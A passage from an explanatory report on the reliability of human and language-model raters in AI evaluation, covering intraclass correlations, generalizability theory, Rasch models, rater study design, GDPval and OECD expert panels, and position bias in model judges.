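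Consistency is the right form for ranking AI systems if the same raters grade every system. If different raters grade different systems, absolute agreement is the safer choice. Absolute agreement is also the right form for judging systems against a fixed pass mark.

The consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the ICC can differ a good deal for model judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. The study's variance components imply that a single score from one judge has an ICC of about 0.72 for consistency and 0.60 for absolute agreement with the other judges.

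Whether to report the reliability of one rater or of an average should depend on how people will use the scores. If a single rater's reliability is 0.30, the average of twelve such raters' scores has a reliability of 0.84, but scores from one rater still have a reliability of only 0.30. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve people and six model judges to score 150 items from six benchmarks. Each panel's average was highly reliable, but the two averages agreed less well with each other. There were also large differences between benchmarks that the pooled figures didn't show. Agreement among the models dropped sharply on the two benchmarks that involve open-ended judgements of quality.

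Researchers also have to decide whether their claim covers only the raters they used or others like them. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022), in *Updated guidelines on selecting an ICC for interrater reliability*, argue that it should seldom, if ever, cover only the raters used. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, allows the narrower claim when a particular panel of models is the measuring instrument. In Kishore's simulated data, narrowing the claim raises reliability from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure doesn't apply to other models, and it stops being useful if a provider withdraws a model from the panel, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 partway through Sunkavalli's study.

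### Generalizability theory

An ICC handles one source of error at a time, and it usually describes individual outputs. A benchmark's users care about the average score of a whole system, which also depends on the choice of tasks. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates several sources of error together and then predicts the reliability of designs that nobody has tried yet. It works in four steps:

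1. Decide what the scores should tell apart (here, the systems) and which conditions could acceptably have been different (here, the tasks and raters).
2. Run a pilot in which every rater grades every system on every task.
3. Estimate the variance components, by extending the subtraction shown above or by fitting a statistical model with a random effect for each source. Kishore got the same values from both methods, to three decimals. The second also copes with gaps, and deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001.
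4. Put the components into a formula for the planned number of tasks and raters.

Suppose the invented office framework switches to grades from 0 to 10, and its pilot gives these components:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 0.50 | Some systems are better overall |
| System by task | 2.00 | Systems are good at different tasks |
| System by rater | 0.10 | Raters favour different systems |
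| Remainder | 1.00 | Everything else, including luck on one run |

For a ranking, the error variance of a system's average is

2.00 ÷ tasks + 0.10 ÷ raters + 1.00 ÷ (tasks × raters)

and reliability, which the theory calls the generalizability coefficient, is 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + error variance). With ten tasks and three raters, the error is 0.200 + 0.033 + 0.033 = 0.267, so reliability is 0.50 ÷ 0.767, or about 0.65. With thirty tasks and one rater, the error is 0.067 + 0.100 + 0.033 = 0.200 and reliability is about 0.71. Both designs need thirty grades per system.

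Adding tasks helps most here because the systems' strengths vary widely from task to task. With ten tasks, reliability could not exceed 0.71 even with unlimited raters, because the 0.200 of error variance from task choice would remain. With one rater, it could not exceed 0.83 even with unlimited tasks, because that rater's preferences for particular systems would not average out. Dividing thirty tasks among three raters, with each rater grading all twelve systems on ten tasks, is better still. This reduces both kinds of error and reaches 0.79 with the same thirty grades per system.

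A fixed pass mark adds two more sources of error, because hard tasks and strict raters lower every system's score. If task difficulty has a variance of 0.60 and rater strictness a variance of 0.30, the error term in the dependability coefficient also includes 0.60 divided by the number of tasks and 0.30 divided by the number of raters.

| Design, thirty grades per system | Ranking | Fixed pass mark |
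|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, three raters on each | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 15 tasks, two raters on each | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 30 tasks, one rater for all | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 30 tasks, divided among three raters | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The single rater is now the worst choice, because nothing offsets that rater's strictness.

Raters can matter much more than they do in this example. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated the variance components for 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups) and nine model judges. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, differences between systems made up only 4.5% of the variance in scores. With one judge, reliability could not exceed 0.60 however many questions the benchmark had, and reaching 0.80 with thirty questions would have taken 25 judges. The panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, which increased the disagreement.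 With only the six current models as judges, the one-judge limit rose to just under 0.80, and five judges were enough to reach 0.80 with thirty questions.

The scoring method mattered more than the size of the panel. Anand used a generic rubric with grades from 0 to 5. On matched material, MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the one-judge limit to 0.986, though that estimate comes from only 11 systems. Comparing answers this way also introduced a new bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

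Running the same judge again is a poor substitute for adding judges. In Sunkavalli's essay study, repeat runs accounted for 7.8% of the variance, while differences in judges' strictness and in their views of particular essays accounted for 31%. In Kishore's simulation, one model with one prompt has a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.93 across runs, but its reliability is 0.74 once other models and prompts count as acceptable alternatives. Five runs raise that to only 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two prompts each give 0.88. Repeat runs can also mislead when they return stored replies. Anand found that the service connecting the study to its judges had at first done this for 99.8% of repeat requests, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

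Pilots with few raters give imprecise components. Kishore's estimate of how much models differ in strictness comes from three models. It is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The variance between systems is also hard to pin down, even with Anand's 42 systems, and every reliability coefficient depends on it. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference between two systems that noise would rarely produce:

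minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

In the office example, this is 1.24 points for thirty tasks with one rater and 1.01 points if three raters divide the tasks. Anand also collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench. The median improvement was 0.17 points on a 0 to 5 scale, and all 17 were below 0.54, the minimum detectable difference with one judge and the benchmark's full 80 questions. That threshold comes from the generic rubric and the nine-judge panel, so it is probably somewhat too high for studies that used MT-Bench's own method.

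### The many-facet Rasch model

Generalizability theory shows how much raters differ as a group. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates how strict each one is, together with the difficulty of each task and the quality of each system. For the office framework it would be

log(chance of grade k ÷ chance of grade k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

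Severity is the rater's strictness, and the threshold reflects how hard it generally is to move up to grade k. All four terms are on the same scale. Suppose a system's quality is 1.5, the task's difficulty is 0.5, the threshold for a grade of 7 is 0 and the rater's severity is 1.0. The right-hand side is 0, so a 7 is as likely as a 6. If the rater's severity were 0, the right-hand side would be 1, and a 7 would be about 2.7 times as likely as a 6.

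The Rasch model improves on averaging mainly when raters grade different outputs. In the office example, suppose strict rater A gives system X an average of 5.8 and lenient rater B gives system Y an average of 6.4. Averages put Y ahead. But if A's grades are 1.0 lower than B's on forty outputs that both graded, X would have got about 6.8 from B and is probably better. The model makes such adjustments for all raters and tasks at once. If A and B have no systems in common, directly or through other raters, there is no way to tell whether A is strict or graded worse systems. When every rater grades every system on every task, the basic model ranks the systems exactly as their averages do.

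The statistical model can still reveal problems with raters and scales. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted it to nine language models' ratings of social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. They placed the language models on a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people, and all nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median person did. Reversing the order of the questions made most of the language models stricter, and the change was statistically significant for four. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, it nearly halved the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer.

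On a well-made scale, each step up should be harder than the last, but the models' thresholds for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were in no consistent order. Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was still 0.758, so agreement alone would not have revealed the fault.

The basic model assumes that a rater is equally strict with every system and that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) reviews versions that relax these assumptions and notes that most still assume that the order in which raters see the work does not affect their severity. The first assumption can fail for model judges. On two of the four English essay sets that Sunkavalli tested, all eleven judges were harsher, relative to human raters, on good essays than on weak ones, which a single severity figure per judge cannot correct.

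Correcting for strictness leaves other disagreements in place, even where the strictness is uniform. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to correct each judge's average error on the Brazilian essays. The typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160, which is still large on a 1,000-point scale.

### When a reliability coefficient describes the questions

All the methods above use several raters. Some coefficients need only one, and evaluators have begun to apply them to model judges. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three of these coefficients on artificial answers to science questions. Each answer was assembled from claims on its own ten-claim checklist, so Zhu knew which claims it contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim was present, and 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong on the 180 answers where its output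 was readable.

The first coefficient, KR-20, is the version of coefficient alpha for yes-or-no items:

KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances ÷ variance of total scores)

K is the number of items, here ten. An item present in a share p of the answers has a variance of p(1 − p). For the true labels, the item variances sum to about 2.47 and the variance of total scores is about 4.67, so KR-20 is 10 ÷ 9 × (1 − 2.47 ÷ 4.67), or about 0.52. To four decimals, KR-20 is 0.5231 for the true labels and 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts. A judge that made no mistakes would also get about 0.52, so this value does not measure the judge's reliability.

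KR-20 mostly reflects the question bank, including the answers and their checklists. With a single judge and a single prompt, the analysis has no separate variance component for the judge. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 for a judge with the same 4.72% error rate, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. The near-identical values in the real test were partly a coincidence. Scattered errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it again. Judge errors can therefore change KR-20, but its value can't be used to work out how many there were.

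The other two warnings concern pass marks. The dependability index is the average squared distance of true scores from the pass mark, divided by the same average for observed scores. It runs from 0 to 1 and is easy to mistake for the chance of a correct pass-or-fail decision. Livingston-Lewis accuracy is such a chance, but it measures how often the decision would match the one from a much larger set of similar checklist items. It therefore counts chance differences in which ten items are on the checklist as error, even if the judge gets all ten right.

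| Claims needed to pass | Judge's actual accuracy | Dependability index: judge | Dependability index: true labels | Livingston-Lewis: judge | Livingston-Lewis: true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The true labels are always correct, so a measure of the judge's accuracy would give them 1.00 in every row. Neither statistic comes close.

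Zhu tested one judge on simple, artificial material and had to exclude 30 of the 210 answers, so the error rate may not hold elsewhere. The argument about KR-20 follows from the formula, so it does not depend on that rate. All three statistics are still useful for questions about the checklist, such as whether its items rank answers consistently.

To learn about the judge, evaluators must have correct labels or vary the scorer, for example by rewording its instructions. Zhu recommends reporting each coefficient beside its value on correct labels, along with the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the absent claims but rejected 0.1% of the present ones, so it would pass too many answers. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those lines.

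## How is a rater study designed, and how well do experts agree about AI output?

Agreement coefficients assume that raters scored the same things by the same rules without influencing each other. Researchers have to arrange this in advance, because no formula can correct for violations. Two large studies of expert judgement show how much these arrangements matter. OpenAI had professionals compare AI systems' work with human work, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, asked computer scientists what AI could do.

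### What raters score

A study first needs a unit, the thing that gets one score. In the invented office framework, the unit could be one reply, a pair of replies to the same complaint, or a system's work as a whole. Giving a whole system one score is quicker than scoring each output, but two raters who both give it a 3 may have been thinking of different replies, and nobody can trace a disagreement to its cause. Scoring single outputs avoids both problems.

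Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, studied ratings of single sentences in which a language model explained what a speaker in an interview meant. Five models wrote 3,560 such sentences about interviews with mathematics teachers, and four trained people scored 60 of them, 12 from each model. The sample included short and long remarks, and complete and broken sentences. This variety suits a study of raters better than a comparison of the models, because each model's outputs concerned different remarks, and some remarks are easier to interpret than others.

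How researchers pick the outputs also affects the coefficient. If they choose obvious successes and failures, raters will agree more than they would on ordinary work. A random sample of the outputs that raters will grade with the framework gives a more representative figure.

### The rubric and its pilot

A rubric should describe every difference that raters have to judge. Han and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence. Their rubric has one description for scores of 1 and 2 and another for scores of 4 and 5, so it doesn't describe how a 4 differs from a 5. All five models had average coherence scores in this upper range, between 4.06 and 4.86. The missing distinction may be one reason why the intraclass correlation for a single rater's coherence scores was only 0.49.

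In the office framework, "answers every point the customer raised and needs no editing" is a better description of a 4 than "excellent reply", because two people can check it against the letter.

In a pilot to test the rubric's wording, a few raters score perhaps 30 outputs independently and then explain their differences to each other. If one rater failed a reply for promising a refund and another thought the rubric didn't cover refunds, the rubric needs a sentence about them. Because the raters remember their decisions about the pilot outputs, researchers test the revised rubric on new ones and leave the pilot scores out of the final coefficient.

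### Raters, training and blinding

The raters in the study should resemble the people who will use the rubric later. If customer-service staff will do the grading, they should take part in the study. The people who wrote the rubric make poor subjects because they share an understanding of it that they didn't write down.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, used graders from the relevant occupation, so nurses judged nursing tasks. The project's experts had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, and had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

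Training should use outputs that do not appear in the study. Otherwise raters can repeat the answers they have just learned, and the coefficient will partly measure memory. Training also limits how far the result generalizes. A kappa of 0.75 from raters with two days of practice is weak evidence of how well new staff would agree if they received only the rubric.

Raters should not know which system produced an output, since a famous name may raise a grade. This is hard to achieve because style can also reveal the source. OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the style alone, and Patwardhan and colleagues list several remaining clues: OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Such clues can increase agreement while making the scores worse, because graders who all distrust machine-made work will all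 mark it down if they recognise it. A simple check is to ask raters at the end to guess the source of each output, and see whether they do better than chance.

### Independent scores and overlapping assignments

Raters should score without seeing each other's marks. Some of their assignments must also overlap, and the pattern of overlap determines which comparisons are possible.

Suppose six raters grade 240 replies, with two raters on each. If rater A always works with B, C with D and E with F, researchers can't compare A's strictness with C's. If each of the 15 possible pairs grades 16 replies instead, every rater still grades 80, and researchers can compare the strictness of all six. Each rater should also grade replies from every system, so that a strict rater doesn't lower the scores of only some systems.

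In the interview study, three of the four raters scored each output. Each rater scored 45 outputs and shared 30 with each of the others. This design is efficient, but it affects the choice of coefficient. Han and colleagues report the consistency form of the intraclass correlation, which ignores differences in strictness between raters, as 0.49 to 0.55 for one rater and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three. However, an output that the strictest rater didn't score got a higher average for that reason alone. The form meant for outputs scored by different sets of raters counts this difference as error, and would probably have given lower values.

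### How many outputs?

The required number depends on how precise the coefficient has to be. Since a confidence interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, a pilot provides the estimate:

outputs needed = pilot outputs × (pilot half-width ÷ wanted half-width)²

The two batches of 100 replies used earlier to illustrate kappa can serve as pilots. In the batch with equal numbers of passes and fails, the 95% interval for kappa ran from 0.44 to 0.75, a half-width of about 0.155. Reducing that to 0.10 requires 100 × 1.55², or about 240 replies. In the mostly-pass batch the half-width was 0.24, so the same precision requires about 580. A study planned for evenly split labels would therefore have far too few replies if most turned out to be good.

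The interview study is small by this standard. With 60 outputs, the 95% interval around its lowest single-rater value, 0.49, runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.63.

If twelve systems answer each complaint, the number of complaints matters more than the number of replies. Extra replies cannot make up for a shortage of raters. An office that mainly wants to catch bad replies can include more of them, but it should weight the results back to the usual mix before reporting a coefficient.

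### Agreement comes before discussion

Suppose the two office raters match on 80 of 100 replies, then discuss the other 20 until they agree on all of them. Percent agreement rises to 100% and kappa to 1.00, but the rubric has not changed. A third rater who missed the discussion would probably still differ from each rater's original verdicts on about one reply in five.

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which scores stay the same when one rater replaces another. Scores given after two raters discuss their ratings cannot be used to measure this, because they are no longer independent. Agreement between them partly reflects how the raters settled their differences, since one may have persuaded the other with evidence or may simply be more senior.

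Discussion is still useful for producing final labels, which may well be better than either rater's own. Measuring the reliability of these labels requires a second pair of raters. The two pairs discuss the same replies separately, and the researchers compare their verdicts.

### Professionals compare human and AI work

GDPval covers 44 occupations, and its main score is the share of tasks on which professionals prefer a model's work to a human expert's. Experts took nearly seven hours on average to complete each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. A grader reads the request and any reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. An expert's first grading of a given task took 109 minutes on average.

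Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model, so even at an hour each, grading one model would take experts almost 2,000 hours. Because of the cost, OpenAI also offers an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. To calculate this figure, they scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores, so a win paired with a tie counts as half an agreement.

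Two experts who gave verdicts at random would also do quite well under this rule. If both use wins, losses and ties at the same rates,

chance agreement = 1 − 2 × wins × losses − ties × (1 − ties)

| Share of verdicts | Chance agreement | Chance-corrected value of 70.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% wins, 50% losses | 50% | 0.42 |
| One-third each of wins, losses and ties | 56% | 0.34 |
| 30% wins, 70% losses | 58% | 0.30 |

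Chance agreement is at least 50% under this rule, so the corrected figure is at most 0.42. Weighted kappa and the ordinal versions of alpha are designed for ordered verdicts like these, though Patwardhan and colleagues call kappa and alpha less directly applicable because of the ordering. The last column of the table works like weighted kappa with linear weights.

Correcting for chance agreement also matters when comparing models. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, won 12.5% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two experts who each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time would agree about 78% of the time. The paper reports higher agreement on less capable models and gives two reasons: their work is easier to tell from a human's, and experts seldom prefer it. The second mostly raises chance agreement, so it isn't evidence that experts judge weak models more reliably.

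Modest agreement makes a model's average much less unreliable than a verdict on one document. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. The standard error of that figure is about 1.1 percentage points if the nine verdicts on a task were unrelated, and at most about 3.4 points if they were always identical. That is precise enough to choose between two models whose averages are far apart.

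Many of the disagreements may have been close calls. OpenAI asked other experts to re-rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred the model's version. In about 29%, the expert called it bad or catastrophic. In the remaining half, the expert considered it acceptable but weaker than the human's, and a different expert could easily prefer the model's version in such pairs.

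### Computer scientists judge AI on an adult skills test

The OECD asked computer scientists whether AI could answer each question in its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which tests people aged 16 to 65 on everyday reading and arithmetic, such as finding a fact in a job advertisement or working out a travel claim. Eleven experts took part in 2016 and 11 in 2021, with six people in both groups. Neither study ran an AI system on the test, so the experts were judging what a system could do if someone built it.

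The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes the 2021 procedure. Experts rated online whether AI could answer 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions. They used a five-step scale from 0% (a firm no) to 100% (a firm yes), and could also answer "Don't know". They were told to assume that a team had a year and a million dollars to adapt existing techniques. Ten days later they met for four hours, each with a handout showing their ratings beside the group's averages. They could change their answers afterwards.

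The study used a version of the Delphi method, which gathers independent judgements, shows them to the group and repeats the process to bring opinions closer together. Because the method aims for consensus, agreement in the last round would not be a useful measure of reliability. That was not a problem here, because none of the 11 experts changed a rating. However, the first-round ratings were not fully independent, because several experts used a mailing list for questions and comments while they were rating.

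The experts disagreed so much about the numeracy questions that in September 2022 the OECD brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning to rate them again. The 2021 results below include the specialists' ratings. A question counts as answerable by AI if most of the experts who gave a definite opinion said AI could answer it.

| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions AI could answer, 2016 | 55% | about 80% |
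| Questions AI could answer, 2021 | 80% | 66% |
| Average size of the majority, 2016 | 75% | 74% |
| Average size of the majority, 2021 | 78% | 62% |
| Questions with a two-thirds majority, 2021 | 48 of 57 | 18 of 56 |
| "Maybe" or "Don't know" answers, 2021 | 20% | 12% |

The experts' majority of 62% on numeracy questions was hardly larger than chance would produce. About 13 of the 15 experts gave a definite opinion on a typical numeracy question, and if 13 people toss coins, the larger side contains about 61% of them on average. On a typical literacy question, about nine experts gave a definite opinion. Chance would produce an average majority of 64%, well below the 78% that the experts reached.

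According to the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, five experts had average numeracy ratings between 0 and 20%, and four had averages between 80 and 100%. Each of these nine gave much the same answer to nearly every question, so their individual ratings were far from random.

The discussion showed that the experts disagreed because they were imagining different AI systems. One question, for example, shows a salesperson's log of work trips and asks for the expenses due on the last trip, which requires multiplying the miles by a fixed rate and adding a daily allowance. Some experts said AI could answer it because a team could train a system on many similar tables. Others said it couldn't because they had in mind a single system that could handle every question in the test, including those with maps, graphs and photographs. The instructions asked for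 one system per subject, but some experts considered each question separately.

The four specialists received clearer instructions, with nine sample questions and a fuller account of the skills tested. Before rating, they also had to describe a single system that could do the whole test. They found the task clear, but their ratings still diverged, with one expert very negative, one mostly positive and two in between. This time they disagreed because three of them counted the progress they expected during the imaginary year of development, while the most negative one rated the techniques available at the time. All four thought that AI could not yet pass the test but soon would. The OECD calls this "quantitative disagreement, qualitative agreement" and concludes that the instructions need a shorter time frame.

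### A trend that depends on the panel

These problems also distorted the comparison between 2016 and 2021, in which AI appeared to get worse at arithmetic. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* calls this result implausible and notes that a single vote often decided whether AI was rated able to answer a question.

The six people who took part in both studies give the opposite result. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* lists their average numeracy ratings:

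| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |

Four of the six experts' ratings rose, one hardly changed and one fell sharply. Rus explained that he had imagined a much more general system the second time. By majority vote, the six judged that AI had improved at every level of difficulty, and that the share of the hardest questions it could answer had risen from 20% to 60%.

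A panel's ratings can depend as much on who sits on it as on what AI can do. Earlier members recommended most of the five experts who joined in 2021. On literacy, two of the five gave the lowest average ratings in the group and another two gave the highest. The experts also rated during a two-day meeting in 2016 but alone before they met in 2021, and this change in procedure may explain part of the fall in numeracy agreement from 74% to 62%.

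The literacy trend is more believable, because agreement was high both times and five of the six returning experts gave higher ratings in 2021. It is still based on few people. The OECD describes the rise in the two groups' average ratings as significant, but the p-value is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

In 2021, most of the experts also predicted that AI would be able to answer every literacy and numeracy question by 2026, and the four specialists expected the same for numeracy. In 2016, three experts had predicted that by 2026 AI would answer only 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. Checking which forecast was closer would require giving current systems the same 113 questions and marking their answers. Success in advanced mathematics would not be enough evidence, because some of the questions are hard for other reasons. For example,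 the experts gave one of their lowest ratings to a question about counting packaged bottles in a photograph, where the arithmetic is trivial but the packaging hides many of the bottles.

### The AI Capability Indicators

In June 2025 the OECD published a trial version of a broader scheme, the AI Capability Indicators. Its nine scales cover abilities such as language, creativity, problem solving and vision. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. The OECD placed AI at level 2 or 3.

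The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales. They used benchmark results where good ones existed and expert judgement elsewhere, for example for social interaction and creativity. They completed the ratings in November 2024. Late that year, 25 researchers reviewed the work, some examining the whole framework and others the scales in their own fields.

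The chapter does not report an agreement coefficient, and the review could not have produced one, because the reviewers had seen the proposed ratings in a finished draft and specialists looked at different scales. Their comments are evidence about the scales' content, such as whether a scale leaves out something important, but not about whether a second group of experts with the same evidence would also have put AI at level 3 for language.

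A separate study could test this by giving the same file of benchmark results to several experts who had no part in writing the scales and asking each to choose levels independently. Nine ratings per expert would be too few, particularly if they were all 2s and 3s, since two experts who chose between those levels at random would match about half the time. The experts could rate both older and newer systems, which would spread the ratings over more levels and provide enough of them to calculate a useful interval.

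The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026 and, in *From PISA to AI*, promised a first comprehensive version once it had collected feedback and worked out a protocol for updates. Its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, has entries up to May 2026 but lists no revised ratings. The page does present a new application, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which compares AI's level on the nine scales with what each occupation requires and treats a small gap as a sign that AI could affect the occupation more. Any disagreement about AI's level on a scale therefore carries over to every occupation that uses that ability.

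The OECD also planned to start a standing panel of experts in 2026 that would answer monthly questions about AI's abilities. This plan would help more with reliability, because if the panel members answer separately and the OECD publishes the spread of their answers, anyone can calculate how well they agree.

### Is disagreement an error or a finding?

One common view is that disagreement between raters is noise, which better instructions and more raters should remove. Another is that competent people can value different things in the same piece of work, so a single correct score may not exist. The two views lead to different predictions, which a study can test.

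The simplest way to tell random slips from stable differences between raters is to have them grade some outputs twice, some weeks apart, without telling them. Suppose each of the two office raters gives the same verdict both times on 90 of 100 replies, but they agree with each other on only 70. If random slips were the only problem, they would agree with each other on about 90. The other 20 points of disagreement come from stable differences in what they look for, which more care will not remove.

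The two camps of experts in the OECD's numeracy ratings disagreed much less about AI than their ratings suggest, even though they were consistent and kept to their ratings after hearing the other side. The OECD reports that both camps seemed to accept that a collection of narrow systems could solve the test and that a system with general mathematical ability was still out of reach. Asking about narrow systems and a general system separately might have produced high agreement on both questions. Instead, the ratings combined answers to different questions into a figure that described neither. The OECD notes that an average near 50% in these data reflects a divided panel and should not be read as medium ability.

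GDPval probably mixes the two kinds of disagreement, because graders considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness. If two accountants disagree about whether a total is right, at least one of them has made a mistake that a third person can check, but there may be nothing to correct when they disagree about whether a slide looks professional. Each preference for one document over another combines these judgements, so it is impossible to tell from the 70.8% how much of the disagreement was error. Separate scores for accuracy and presentation would help, as would a second, blind round of grading by the same experts.

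Researchers can reasonably correct a wrong total before they publish a score, but when raters disagree about taste or priorities, they would do better to publish the split. If two of three professionals prefer the model's letter because it is brief and the third rejects it because it leaves out the legal basis, a majority vote records a win for the model and omits an objection that a law firm would want to know about.

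## Can a language model stand in for human raters?

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators have a strong reason to use model judges instead. Whether a judge can replace people depends on three things, and each needs separate evidence. The judge should give the same verdict when given the same output again. Its verdicts should match those of competent people. Its errors should also be equally common for every system, because a judge that errs more often in one system's favour can rank that system first even if it usually agrees with people.

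### A judge can repeat the same bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments of which answer in a pair was better. Seventeen of the judges saw the same pairs three to five times, and their verdicts on MT-Bench were very stable, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 across the repeats.

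The researchers also swapped the order of the two answers. Five of the judges show how little the two results have to do with each other:

| Judge | Alpha across repeats, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
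| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Repeating a comparison in the same order cannot reveal this bias, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. On MT-Bench, the most repeatable judge was also the one most affected by swapping the order of the answers. It did even worse on JudgeBench, where labels reflect objective correctness rather than taste.

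Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between one half and the first answer's share of wins. They report 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and call anything above 0.10 severe. Both values look about twice as large as they should be. When a judge sees every pair in both orders, an unchanged verdict gives one win to each position, so only changed verdicts can move the first answer's share away from one half. If 18.9% of verdicts change, the first answer can win at most about 59.5% of the time, a bias of 0.095, unless ties are very common. The published values may instead be the difference between the two positions' win rates. Qwen's bias would then be just below the paper's threshold for severe, but a judge that changes 37% of its JudgeBench verdicts after a swap is still a poor one.

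An evaluator can remove most of the advantage by showing every pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdict changes.

### Repeatability depends on the settings

Norman and colleagues set the judge models' randomness to the minimum and switched off or limited their reasoning. With ordinary sampling, verdicts can vary much more. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on part of MT-Bench and found alphas between 0.27 and 0.56. The most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of pairs.

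Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that turning sampling off, the obvious remedy, makes judges less accurate, but their evidence is thin. On a test of whether summaries were faithful to their sources, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the typical difference between single runs. A majority vote over three runs had a clearer effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over the average single run.

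In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's usual choice, and a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% probability of matching the 50-run result. Extra runs only bring the vote closer to the model's most frequent verdict, so they do not correct a bias that affects every run.

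A judge may also react to trivial changes in its instructions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven judges four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model, lets them separate the quality of an output from the effect of the prompt. They assume that

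chance of grade k or higher = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (quality − threshold for k)))

An output's quality is the same under all four prompts, but each prompt has its own thresholds and discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of reaching a given score rises with quality. If discrimination is 2 and an output's quality is 0.5 above the threshold for a 4, the output has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If a typo in the prompt raises that threshold by 0.5, the chance falls to 50%.

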